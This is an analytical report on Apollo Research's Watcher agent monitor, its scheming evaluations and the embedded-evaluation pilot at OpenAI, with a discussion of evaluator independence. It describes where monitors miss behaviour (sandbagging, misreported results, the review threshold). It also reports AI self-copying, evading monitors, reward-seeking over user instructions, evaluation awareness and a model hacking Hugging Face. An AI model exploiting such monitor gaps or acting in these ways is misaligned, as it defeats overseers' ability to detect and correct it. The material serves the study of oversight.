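Watcher records the full conversation between developer and agent, including source code and any passwords the agent comes across. In the free version, these records go to Apollo's cloud. A company can instead run Watcher on its own servers, and Apollo then receives nothing, according to Apollo Research's *Security*. By default, this self-hosted setup still sends session content to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models score it, and keeps the records indefinitely. In February, Apollo had promised that customers could run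 Watcher so that sensitive logs "never leave your control". This is true only if the customer also replaces the default models with its own. The extra exposure is limited, though, because a company that uses Claude Code or Codex already sends its code to Anthropic or OpenAI.

Under its May 2026 terms, Apollo may use uploaded customer data to improve its service, unless the customer's plan provides otherwise, and it owns any de-identified data it derives from those uploads. The terms generally limit Apollo's liability to the fees a customer has paid, so free users could usually claim nothing if Watcher missed a serious problem.

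### Which customer problems resemble scheming

Apollo's founders set out to study models that deceive people on purpose, but leaked secrets and deleted files are mostly accidents. Watcher Live, the part of the product that blocks actions, currently covers 13 types of harm, some much closer to deliberate deception than others.

Watcher's checks for leaks are fairly well suited to catching scheming, because an agent that sends out a password by mistake takes the same action as one that does it deliberately, and Watcher can block it whatever the motive. The same applies to an agent that switches off logging, gives itself wider permissions or starts another agent outside the monitor's view. All three are on Apollo's list, and a scheming model might need to do any of them. Watcher would presumably also classify the attempts at self-copying in Apollo's 2024 tests as an unauthorised movement of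 data.

When an agent deletes files, the owner usually notices soon, and the cause is often that the agent misunderstood its task. Preventing such accidents is useful, but it teaches Apollo little about models that hide their goals. Much the same is true of crashed servers and unapproved software packages.

Sandbagging, or deliberately poor work, is even harder for Watcher to catch because it need not involve any dangerous action. Apollo designed a slower review of whole sessions to find patterns such as an agent claiming to have finished when it has not. The current product page, *AI Agent Monitoring*, advertises a review of every session. But according to the documentation, the thorough review starts automatically only if the stronger model scored at least one action 7 or higher. If an agent misreports its results but does nothing dangerous, its session gets only an automatic summary unless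 somebody asks for a full report.

The best argument that Watcher serves the mission is Apollo's definition of severity. The score reflects how much damage an action does and whether the action suggests that the agent no longer follows the user's intentions. Most failures today are of the first kind. Apollo expects departures from the user's intentions to matter more as agents work for longer, and a monitor that learned to recognise them would be useful against scheming.

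In Apollo's test, Watcher flagged every case at severity 9 and 10, so all the severe cases it missed were at 8. Level 8 includes agents that are plausibly deceptive or are weakening future oversight, along with some destructive actions and data leaks. Apollo does not say which of these Watcher missed. The top of the scale is a catastrophe for the customer's organisation, not for the world.

Watcher shows slight signs of the sideways pull that Hobbhahn warned about. In February, Apollo listed deception among the more than twenty failures that Watcher could detect. A later technical guide, Apollo Research's *Watcher*, describes a default monitor for whole sessions that scored nine harms, all conventional security problems. It graded them by their consequences for the organisation, not just by how odd the agent's behaviour looked. That is sensible for a security team, but a researcher looking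 for early scheming would want to see odd behaviour that had not yet done any harm. However, the newer Watcher Live covers attempts to undermine oversight, and Apollo says in its job adverts that Watcher tackles deception as well as security.

### What Apollo could learn from customers

Customers' sessions could show Apollo how often agents deceive people in actual use, which its own tests cannot. They would also avoid much of the problem that made the 2025 training study hard to interpret, because a developer's ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

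Apollo says it has analysed tens of thousands of real sessions and found more than 40 recurring types of failure. Its pitch to security teams, also titled *Watcher*, describes turning flagged sessions into test cases to check whether a changed monitor would have caught the problem earlier.

However, Apollo receives no data from companies that run Watcher on their own servers, and companies with the most sensitive work are the most likely to do so. The published tests of Watcher Live used Apollo's own sessions and a dataset called SWE-chat. There is no public sign yet that customers' data have led to a finding about scheming. Even with the data, someone would have to check by hand whether any deception Watcher flagged was real.

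### How separate the product team is

In January, Apollo Research promised "a separate product arm" alongside its research. The separation was loose at first. *Full-stack Engineer (Product)*, an Apollo job advert from about the same time, describes Hobbhahn as both chief executive and head of product. Engineers from the evaluations team were to help turn internal tools into products. By May, Apollo Research had a single monitoring team with research and product subteams that "feed into each other". The team publishes some of its research, and Apollo Research's list of monitoring papers includes work on how to write good instructions for a monitor.

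The product team had grown by about August. Another Apollo Research job advert, *Forward Deployed Engineer (Product)*, names five engineers, three research scientists and one person in charge of bringing the product to market. It says Hobbhahn "advises the team", although the company's About page still lists him under "Monitoring & Product".

Product and research need to work together to some extent, since the product is supposed to improve the research. The more important question is whether sales can influence the people who test frontier models, because some of the companies whose models they test might also buy Watcher. The testers are on a separate team from the product staff, under a head of research, Alexander Meinke, but both teams ultimately answer to Hobbhahn.

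### Who uses it

Apollo has not published Watcher's revenue or named a paying customer. Its terms require a customer's written consent before Apollo can name them, which may explain why it has named none. SiliconANGLE (2026) independently named Apollo as one of Tailscale's partners, but this doesn't show that Tailscale pays for Watcher.

The best evidence of how much Watcher is used comes from Apollo's job adverts. In the August advert, Apollo says that Watcher monitors "billions of agent tokens per month" at multinationals and at fast-growing companies that build agents. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Apollo's own staff run about 400 billion tokens a month through AI agents, according to its *Security Engineer* advert. If "billions" means fewer than 100 billion, Apollo's staff use at least four times as many tokens as Watcher monitors for all its customers, though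 the two figures may not count tokens in the same way.

Watcher also competes with free alternatives. Claude Code has an "auto mode" and Codex an "auto-review" that decide which actions need a person's approval. Apollo calls these good products, but argues that Watcher lets a company apply the same rules to different agents and see all its developers' sessions in one place. Watcher also combines models from different developers because, in Apollo's experience, GPT models are too suspicious and Claude models too trusting of their own reasoning. A company that uses only one agent may well decide that the built-in monitor is good enough.

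Large customers need a lot of help. Every deployment that the August advert describes involves custom engineering, and the new engineer would spend about 30% of the job supporting customers and passing on their feedback. One sample task is to win back a customer whose monitors raise too many alarms and whose head of security is questioning the renewal, so Apollo had, or at least expected, contracts to renew. Unless Apollo can automate more of this work, Watcher's sales to large companies will grow only about as fast as Apollo can hire engineers to support them.

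## Apollo's research and testing since the change

When Apollo Research announced the change in January, it promised to expand its research, evaluations and governance work as well as sell products. By May, its researchers had begun to give priority to what they call the "science of scheming", the study of whether and how scheming will arise in future AI systems. They put evaluations of existing models second because, Apollo Research wrote, these "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

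Apollo's researchers want to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. They worry most about reinforcement learning on long tasks. A model that works on a task for days has many chances to break a rule or mislead its overseers, and if the result looks good, training rewards whatever the model did to get there. The researchers also study "oversight gaming", in which a model adjusts its behaviour to what its overseers seem to be checking. Apollo still needs evaluations for this work because it has to observe many models to distinguish a general pattern from behaviour specific to one model.

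This choice is slightly surprising for a new company, because AI developers have an obvious use for tests of models they are about to release and less use for research on models they have not built yet. If Apollo had already begun to choose its work by what sells, it would probably have moved towards pre-release testing instead.

### The models Apollo tested

Apollo Research lists five completed assessments between January and July 2026 on *A Science of Scheming*, a page that collects its papers and its contributions to developers' published safety reports.

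| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer | Apollo's main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | Near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, above human baselines |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Thinking | OpenAI | Low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage, similar to earlier models |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | No evidence of substantially higher risk from scheming than in earlier models |
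| 26 May | Muse Spark | Meta | The highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | No evidence of substantially higher risk from scheming than in the comparison models |

There were three in the same months of 2025, but two of those each covered a pair of models, so the increase is modest. Apollo may also have tested models privately. OpenAI made four of the five models in the table and accounts for 12 of the 16 entries on the list since August 2024.

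Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, in-context scheming and sabotage. It compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with earlier checkpoints (versions saved during development), so its conclusion is relative to them. If each new model schemed 15% more often than the last, no comparison between consecutive models would look alarming, but the rate would double in five releases. Comparing a new model with several older ones makes such a slow rise easier to notice, if they go back far enough.

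Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a more serious problem. If Muse Spark often recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Evaluation awareness may also explain a sixth entry on the list, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo looked at a checkpoint of the model in February but declined to provide a formal assessment. The entry gives no reason, but Apollo had found strong evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few months earlier. Declining was probably worse for business, but it was better than issuing a reassuring report that the tests could not support.

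### Whether models behave well or please the grader

In July Apollo published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study with OpenAI. Visible misbehaviour was falling in frontier models. This could mean that the models were becoming aligned, or that they were getting better at doing whatever they believed would be rewarded by their grader, the person or program that scores a model's work during training. Ordinary tests can't easily distinguish these explanations, because a grader usually rewards the behaviour the developer wants.

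The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the technique as contrastive fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Researchers write documents that present a claim as fact, then train a model on them until it acts as if the claim were true. "Contrastive" means they compare the effects of opposing beliefs.

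Suppose one copy of a model learns that graders prefer short answers and another learns that they prefer long ones (an invented example). A user then asks both copies for a long answer. A model guided only by the user's request will write a long answer in both cases. If the first copy writes a short one, its belief about the grader has overridden the request, and the difference between the two copies' answers measures reward-seeking. This test is more reliable than asking the model about its motives, since a reward-seeking model would also answer that question in the way it expects the grader to like.

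Apollo Research reports that production reinforcement learning, the kind OpenAI uses for its products, increases reward-seeking. As this training progressed, models could increasingly favour what they believed the grader wanted over users' instructions and even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

A reward-seeking model is not necessarily scheming, since it may have no long-term goal and may behave well wherever it expects somebody to check. But the result makes a falling rate of misbehaviour much weaker evidence of alignment, including the drop in Apollo's own 2025 anti-scheming study. One reason for caution about this result is that beliefs from synthetic documents may not affect a model in quite the same way as beliefs it forms in ordinary training.

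Other joint research with OpenAI suggests the same. By May, Apollo Research said it had shown that extensive reasoning about oversight can emerge naturally in frontier training, and that models appear more aligned when they reason about oversight. Researchers can now study naturally occurring examples of this reasoning, whereas a year earlier they had to construct their own.

### Governance work and new offices

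Apollo's governance team works on loss of control, the risks of AI that companies use internally, and automated AI research. Charlotte Stix, who heads the team, led the chapter on loss of control in the International AI Safety Report 2026. The team planned to focus for the rest of the year on automated research, particularly "AI handoff", the process by which people transfer important decisions to AI systems.

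Apollo Research also planned to open a Washington office in June 2026, citing much greater interest from the US government. In September, Hobbhahn testified before the US Senate. According to Apollo's summary, he argued that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse and proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception. Apollo sells monitoring tools, so it benefits when senators worry about deceptive AI, but its own research supports his point about detection tools.

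The San Francisco office had three people in May, and Apollo wanted more than ten there by the end of the year. That would put a sizeable team close to OpenAI and several other developers. Of the three promises Apollo made in January, the one on governance has the clearest evidence of growth. The research promise is harder to judge, because one study done with access to a frontier company's training may be as valuable as several done without it.

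### Why Apollo wants to test unfinished models

In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access to its models, records and staff. Until recently, evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late.

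AI companies use their own models internally, often long before releasing them. During that time, a misaligned model could set up a copy of itself outside the company's control or corrupt the training of its successor. The danger also depends on conditions at the company, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to worrying behavior. A tester with access only to the model cannot examine these conditions.

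Evaluation awareness adds to the problem because a final model may recognise an outsider's test. Earlier checkpoints and records of actual work can show how its behaviour developed. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* made the related argument that "black-box" tests remain useful as a first check but are increasingly unreliable for insidious behaviour such as deception.

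Apollo's main example is an OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Apollo, tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this because it happened much earlier in development. The hack is good evidence that waiting to test until a model is finished is too late, but weaker evidence that embedded evaluators would have prevented it. They could have been looking at another model that week, or could have found the problem and failed to persuade anyone to stop.

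### Four claims about subversion

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that an AI developer make specific safety claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them, then report on them publicly. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

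A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims about scheming. They concern "subversion", a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment and control mechanisms or those of its successors. Subversion is narrower than scheming in general. For example, a coding agent that lies to a customer about finishing a task has not necessarily subverted its developer's controls.

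The OpenAI pilot uses almost the same four claims. The wording of each one implies what evaluators would need to see.

| Claim | What evaluators would need |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training data, reward rules and checkpoints from the whole training process |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | The models themselves, freedom to design tests, and enough computing |
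| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Records from every kind of internal use, including cases the monitors missed |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Full chains of thought and the monitoring systems that read them |

The claim about internal use is especially hard to verify because it is a claim that something never happened. If one internal session in 10,000 contained an attempt at subversion, evaluators who read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions would have about a 10% chance of finding one. They would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Even a million sessions from one department would provide no evidence about the others.

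Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, doubts that verification is the right aim for now. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have evaluators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, gathering evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers could then judge the evaluators too, and an AI company would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

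This criticism only partly applies to Apollo's four claims, because Apollo wrote them itself and made them more specific than most. But nobody has settled how strong an evaluation must be to count as "strong". If a test fails to elicit subversion, the model may be safe or the test may be poor. Cotra's approach has its own weakness, since an open-ended investigation can produce a lot of interesting evidence without establishing whether a model is safe enough to use.

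### The OpenAI pilot

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Apollo will test the claims in two stages and publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability.

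Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the access that OpenAI offered Apollo for the first stage. It includes selected public and unreleased models, selected checkpoints, relevant training data and evaluation results, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Apollo would also get monitoring systems, examples of flagged behaviour, conversations with researchers, and the computing it needs for its own tests. This is far more than a tester normally gets with a final checkpoint, but OpenAI controls which models are selected and which data count as relevant.

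Apollo's reports will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if it supports one of Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Since the evidence for an unfavourable finding about unreleased models will often be confidential, this restriction would offer little protection by itself. The stronger protection is Apollo's right to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

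Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If, hypothetically, an engineer told an Apollo evaluator that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run, Apollo could look for confirmation in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

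The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and half-remembered details. It also lets the company keep an accurate but embarrassing remark out of the report if no records support it. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something but would have to guess how important it was.

Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. This right is useful because an AI company that restricts access cannot present the report as a full examination. But it does not give Apollo the missing access, and a report that mostly explains what the evaluators could not see would be a poor result for everybody.

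OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets rules on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and the time between a finding and its publication. Conflict disclosures reveal ties that might bias an evaluator, such as shares in the company. Cooling-off periods usually restrict people from moving straight between an evaluator and the company it evaluates, because someone who hopes to be hired by the company soon has a reason to be lenient. The delay before publication gives the developer time to fix a problem before others can exploit it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had asked for such time in its principles for outside assessors, published in September.

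It is unclear whether OpenAI is paying Apollo for the pilot. Apollo generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price, and it does not accept payment that depends on its results.

### The dispute over access

Anthropic had promised to give independent embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the November pilots fell far short of this promise. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

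Apollo had asked for "employee-equivalent access" in September. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo also said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In the title of its announcement, Apollo calls the work a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations, and the wording seems deliberate. Apollo evidently thought limited access was worth accepting as a first step if it could be open about the limits.

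OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the claim about the Accord is plausible, but fears that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge. He also credits the company with voluntarily starting a useful programme with credible evaluators.

The disagreement became sharper in early December, when Alexander Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". News reports attributed the complaint to Apollo as an organisation, but the words they quote are Meinke's. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, also quotes a memo in which Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, said the access was less than OpenAI had announced and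 "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied, according to Faisal, that Meinke had misdescribed the "initial access" OpenAI planned to give Apollo. Chen was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

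Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had listed specific access only for the first stage, so it may regard a narrow start as consistent with the plan. Meinke complained about the full scope, which suggests Apollo did not expect much more to follow. OpenAI could settle this by publishing what it intends to provide in each stage.

If Meinke is right, the pilot cannot do what OpenAI said it would. Examining one part of one model's training could disprove the claim that training did not incentivise subversion, with a single clear counterexample, but could not confirm it, because the problem might lie in another part. It would also reveal very little about internal use. Apollo would still learn something about how OpenAI trains its models, and could publish it, but a favourable report would deserve little weight.

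The dispute matters beyond the two companies because, according to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted public oversight by arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and offers outside evaluators such as Apollo as the alternative. Outside evaluators can fill that role only if they can see enough to reach an unfavourable conclusion.

Apollo has also shown that it is willing to criticise the AI company whose models it tests most often. Its head of research did so publicly less than three weeks into the pilot, while Apollo was still negotiating for more access. Apollo's right to discuss the limits of its work probably made this easier, but he did not have to use it so soon.

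### What non-profits did in the same year

Apollo, METR and Transluce all agreed to embedded assessments at OpenAI at about the same time. METR and Transluce are non-profits, so Apollo did not need to become a company to get this access.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, starting in early December. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also study evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents that are not public. OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace, but Transluce does not accept payment.

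Under its terms with Transluce, OpenAI has to approve the staff who take part, may request redactions of non-public information, and does not allow Transluce to publish results about internal-only models, whose risks Apollo says outsiders most need to examine. But the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. Transluce will also publish a record of what it asked to see and whether OpenAI agreed. The two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

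METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can choose its own priorities within that run. Like Apollo's assessment, METR's covers one part of a model's training. That is enough for METR's task, but Apollo has to test four claims that extend well beyond the part it assesses.

METR had already done similar work on the internal models of four frontier AI companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which Apollo also assessed. METR (2026) ran that test under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. A non-profit can therefore work under tighter publication terms than a company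 does.

Apollo and Goodfire are both PBCs, but Apollo's pilot resembles Transluce's more closely than Goodfire's does. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. The terms of the pilots seem to depend more on the task and the negotiations than on the assessor's legal form.

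Investors' money may have helped Apollo run a pilot of this size. The pilot involves six people for four months, a large commitment for an organisation that had struggled to hire, and the San Francisco office makes it easier to work on site. But the non-profit had already built the relationship with OpenAI and much of the expertise that the pilot depends on. Apollo first tested a model for OpenAI in 2024 and ran a joint training study with the company in 2025.

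Building Watcher for customers may teach Apollo how monitors fail, which would help it judge whether OpenAI's monitors would detect subversion. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026) proposes six further claims for testing whether a developer's monitors would notice a rogue agent and whether the developer would disclose the incident properly. They cover, for example, whether the monitors watch every internal use and whether anyone can trust the AI models that do the watching. Apollo's experience with Watcher should help it test such claims. But METR, which does not sell a monitor, has already stress-tested OpenAI's and has provisionally agreed to do so again.

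## Can an evaluator that sells to AI companies be independent?

An AI company that hires Apollo chooses its evaluator, pays it and controls what it can see. The same company might also buy Watcher. This gives Apollo reasons to please the company, even if the company never asks for a favorable report.

Suppose an AI company pays an evaluator $500,000 a year for tests, and an unfavourable report would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 70%. Reporting honestly would then cost the evaluator $100,000 on average. If the company also pays $2 million a year for monitoring software, and would renew or cancel both contracts together, the same report would cost $500,000 on average. The evaluator faces this loss even though its fee never depends on what it finds, because the client can choose not to renew.

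But an evaluator also has a reputation to protect. Its approval is worth paying for only if other people believe it, so an evaluator caught covering up one client's problems could lose every client. However, this discourages leniency only if outsiders can detect it, and leniency rarely takes the form of a false statement. An evaluator can choose an easier test, stop looking a week earlier, or describe an ambiguous result favorably.

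Selling monitors also creates the opposite temptation, to overstate risks, because frightening findings help sales. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo's job in the OpenAI pilot includes judging whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect covert misbehaviour. Apollo's Watcher competes with the reviewer built into OpenAI's Codex, so a sceptic could dismiss a harsh verdict as an attempt to discredit a rival product. If OpenAI bought Watcher for internal use, Apollo would be evaluating its own product. These biases don't reliably cancel out, and readers of Apollo's reports can't know which way to correct for them.

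### Apollo's four rules

Apollo Research published four rules on conflicts of interest on 26 November 2025, eight weeks before it announced the change. It called them "some details" of an internal policy, so the unpublished part may address some of the gaps described below.

| Apollo's rule | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No work for which the pay depends on the outcome | A reward for a good result | The hope of another contract |
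| No miscellaneous grants or investments, outside the evaluation contracts, from organisations it tests or expects to test | Gifts and shareholdings that buy goodwill | Product sales, which are neither grants nor investments |
| No one with a financial interest in an organisation takes part in evaluating it | An evaluator's own shares in the AI company | The interest that all staff have in Apollo's sales |
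| No work that would misrepresent its research or results | Demands for a distorted report | A decision to publish nothing |

The second rule made more sense for a non-profit with little to sell. A frontier AI company that wanted to keep Apollo friendly could no longer give it a grant, but nothing in the published wording would stop the company from buying a large Watcher subscription.

The third rule works when a few people have a conflict, because colleagues can replace them. It would not work if OpenAI became one of Watcher's main customers. Everybody who owned Apollo shares, or whose salary depended on product revenue, could then lose money if Apollo angered OpenAI, and Apollo could not recuse its whole staff. Keeping the testers on a separate team reduces day-to-day pressure on them, but they still work for the same company.

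The fourth rule arguably also forbids a report that leaves out the most important result, since that would misrepresent the research. But it lets Apollo publish no report at all. Under Apollo's publishing norms, every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and someone has to make the case for lowering it. That is sensible for research that could help an attacker, but it also keeps embarrassing findings private by default. Outsiders can't tell whether Apollo withheld a finding out of caution or as a favor to a client. The OpenAI pilot is better in this respect because Apollo announced two public reports before it knew what they would contain.

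Apollo defends its fees as part of building a healthy evaluation industry that pays evaluators fairly. It generally asks for a market price "until the ecosystem has reached an ideal state where other mechanisms may be promising", so it regards payment by the client as a stopgap. This is reasonable, since someone still has to fund free work and an underpaid evaluator tends to do less careful work. But Apollo doesn't publish how much of its income comes from the companies it tests, or from the largest of them. That share matters because an evaluator can more easily risk offending a client that supplies 5% of its revenue than one that supplies 50%.

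Apollo also pays AI companies. By default, Watcher uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic to score agents' actions, and Apollo's staff run about 400 billion tokens a month through AI agents. At an assumed average price of 50 cents per million tokens, the staff's use alone would cost $2.4 million a year. A discount from an AI company could therefore be worth a lot to Apollo, and the four rules do not clearly cover discounts. Non-profits can depend on AI companies in a similar way. METR, a non-profit, acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

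### What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations. It planned to release AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, at its public launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's invitation to the event, *AI Evaluator Forum*. The Forum later went further on 18 September 2026, when it published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about embedded evaluations. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

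The signatories set five conditions. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, subject only to a time-limited process for redacting sensitive information. AI companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees.

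The independence condition is the difficult one for Apollo. At a minimum, an embedded evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company or take orders from one, should accept no payment that depends on its findings, and "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. The word "other" appears to allow paid evaluations, but a large sale of Watcher would not be allowed. The letter doesn't define "significant", but a $20,000 trial would probably be allowed and a contract worth millions would not.

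Apollo's rules satisfy the part about contingent pay, and its refusal of investments from organisations it tests mostly satisfies the part about ownership. On commercial business, there is no public evidence that any company whose models Apollo tests is paying for Watcher. But Apollo announced in January that its product would give priority to "companies at the frontier of AI agent development or usage". That description fits OpenAI and Anthropic very well, so Apollo could break the condition by carrying out its plan.

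All the signatories signed in a personal capacity, so the letter does not commit Apollo. It is unclear whether Apollo belongs to the Forum. However, the signatories include Daniel Kokotajlo, Apollo's mission director, as well as David Duvenaud and Owain Evans, whom Apollo lists as advisers. Kokotajlo has publicly endorsed a limit that Apollo has not adopted, and he is well placed to propose it to the board.

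The letter also calls for funding mechanisms that give evaluators confidence they will keep their money after an unwelcome finding. Apollo's investors may make it more independent in this respect, because an evaluator with two years of cash can afford to lose a client, unlike one that relies on its next contract to cover its expenses. The effect fades as the cash runs out, and investors who expect fast growth may dislike losing a large customer more than a charity's donors would.

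Evaluators who follow AEF-1 must publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows how much an evaluator can disclose. Donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and donations from OpenAI employees another 6%. The donors put no restrictions on how Transluce used the money, and the AI developers paid it nothing. By 3 November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations, and it promises to label any it does. Transluce also recuses staff whose spouse or dependant has a significant financial interest in the developer, while Apollo's published rule leaves this unspecified.

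Transluce allows itself to sell evaluations and products to AI developers, as long as it discloses the share of its revenue that comes from them. If Anthropic paid a large sum for Docent, Transluce, though a charity, would face the same conflict of interest as Apollo would with Watcher. The practical difference at present is that readers can see what Transluce receives from the industry but not what Apollo receives.

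### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when clients pay their auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to have a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state's regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, one of which, with 240 plants, kept the existing system.

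For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors therefore missed at least 52 of every 59 violators. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that actually broke the rules. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new system also later polluted less.

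This is strong evidence that ordinary professionals will slant their results when the client hires and pays them, but it doesn't show how much the same arrangement biases Apollo. Competition had pushed many audit fees in Gujarat below the cost of a proper audit, and the reports went to a regulator that could punish the plant. Apollo charges market prices and publishes under its own name, and most of its staff could earn more elsewhere. It has also behaved in ways that would soon have left a Gujarat auditor without clients. It declined to give Claude Opus 4.6 a formal assessment when it could have written a mild one, and its head of research criticised OpenAI in public during the pilot.

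On the other hand, leniency would be harder to catch in Apollo's work, because a second technician can measure the same chimney again but there is no agreed instrument for measuring scheming. The closest equivalent is for another evaluator to test the same model, as when METR and Apollo both tested GPT-5.6 Sol. But if two evaluators use different methods and disagree, nobody can be sure which was too lenient. Apollo isn't known to have softened a result, but for this reason that is only modest evidence that it never has.

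The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't cleanly isolate the effect of each. A central pool of money might achieve little without the repeat measurements. The regulator could impose the new system because the law already required the audits, but an AI company that gives evaluators access voluntarily can refuse it to one it doesn't want.

No comparable experiment exists on selling other products to the same client, but *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points to a famous case. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen failed to act on signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed in 2001. One scandal can't show how often consulting corrupts an audit, but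 it does show that an auditor can earn more from a client's other business than from the audit. A similar imbalance is quite likely for an evaluator with a successful software product.

### Donors with a stake in AI

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that replacing sales to AI companies with philanthropic funding would not solve the problem of independence. He traced the money and careers behind the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations and repeatedly found the same people and funders. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspect oil companies, and whether it would reassure them if the money passed through a charity first.

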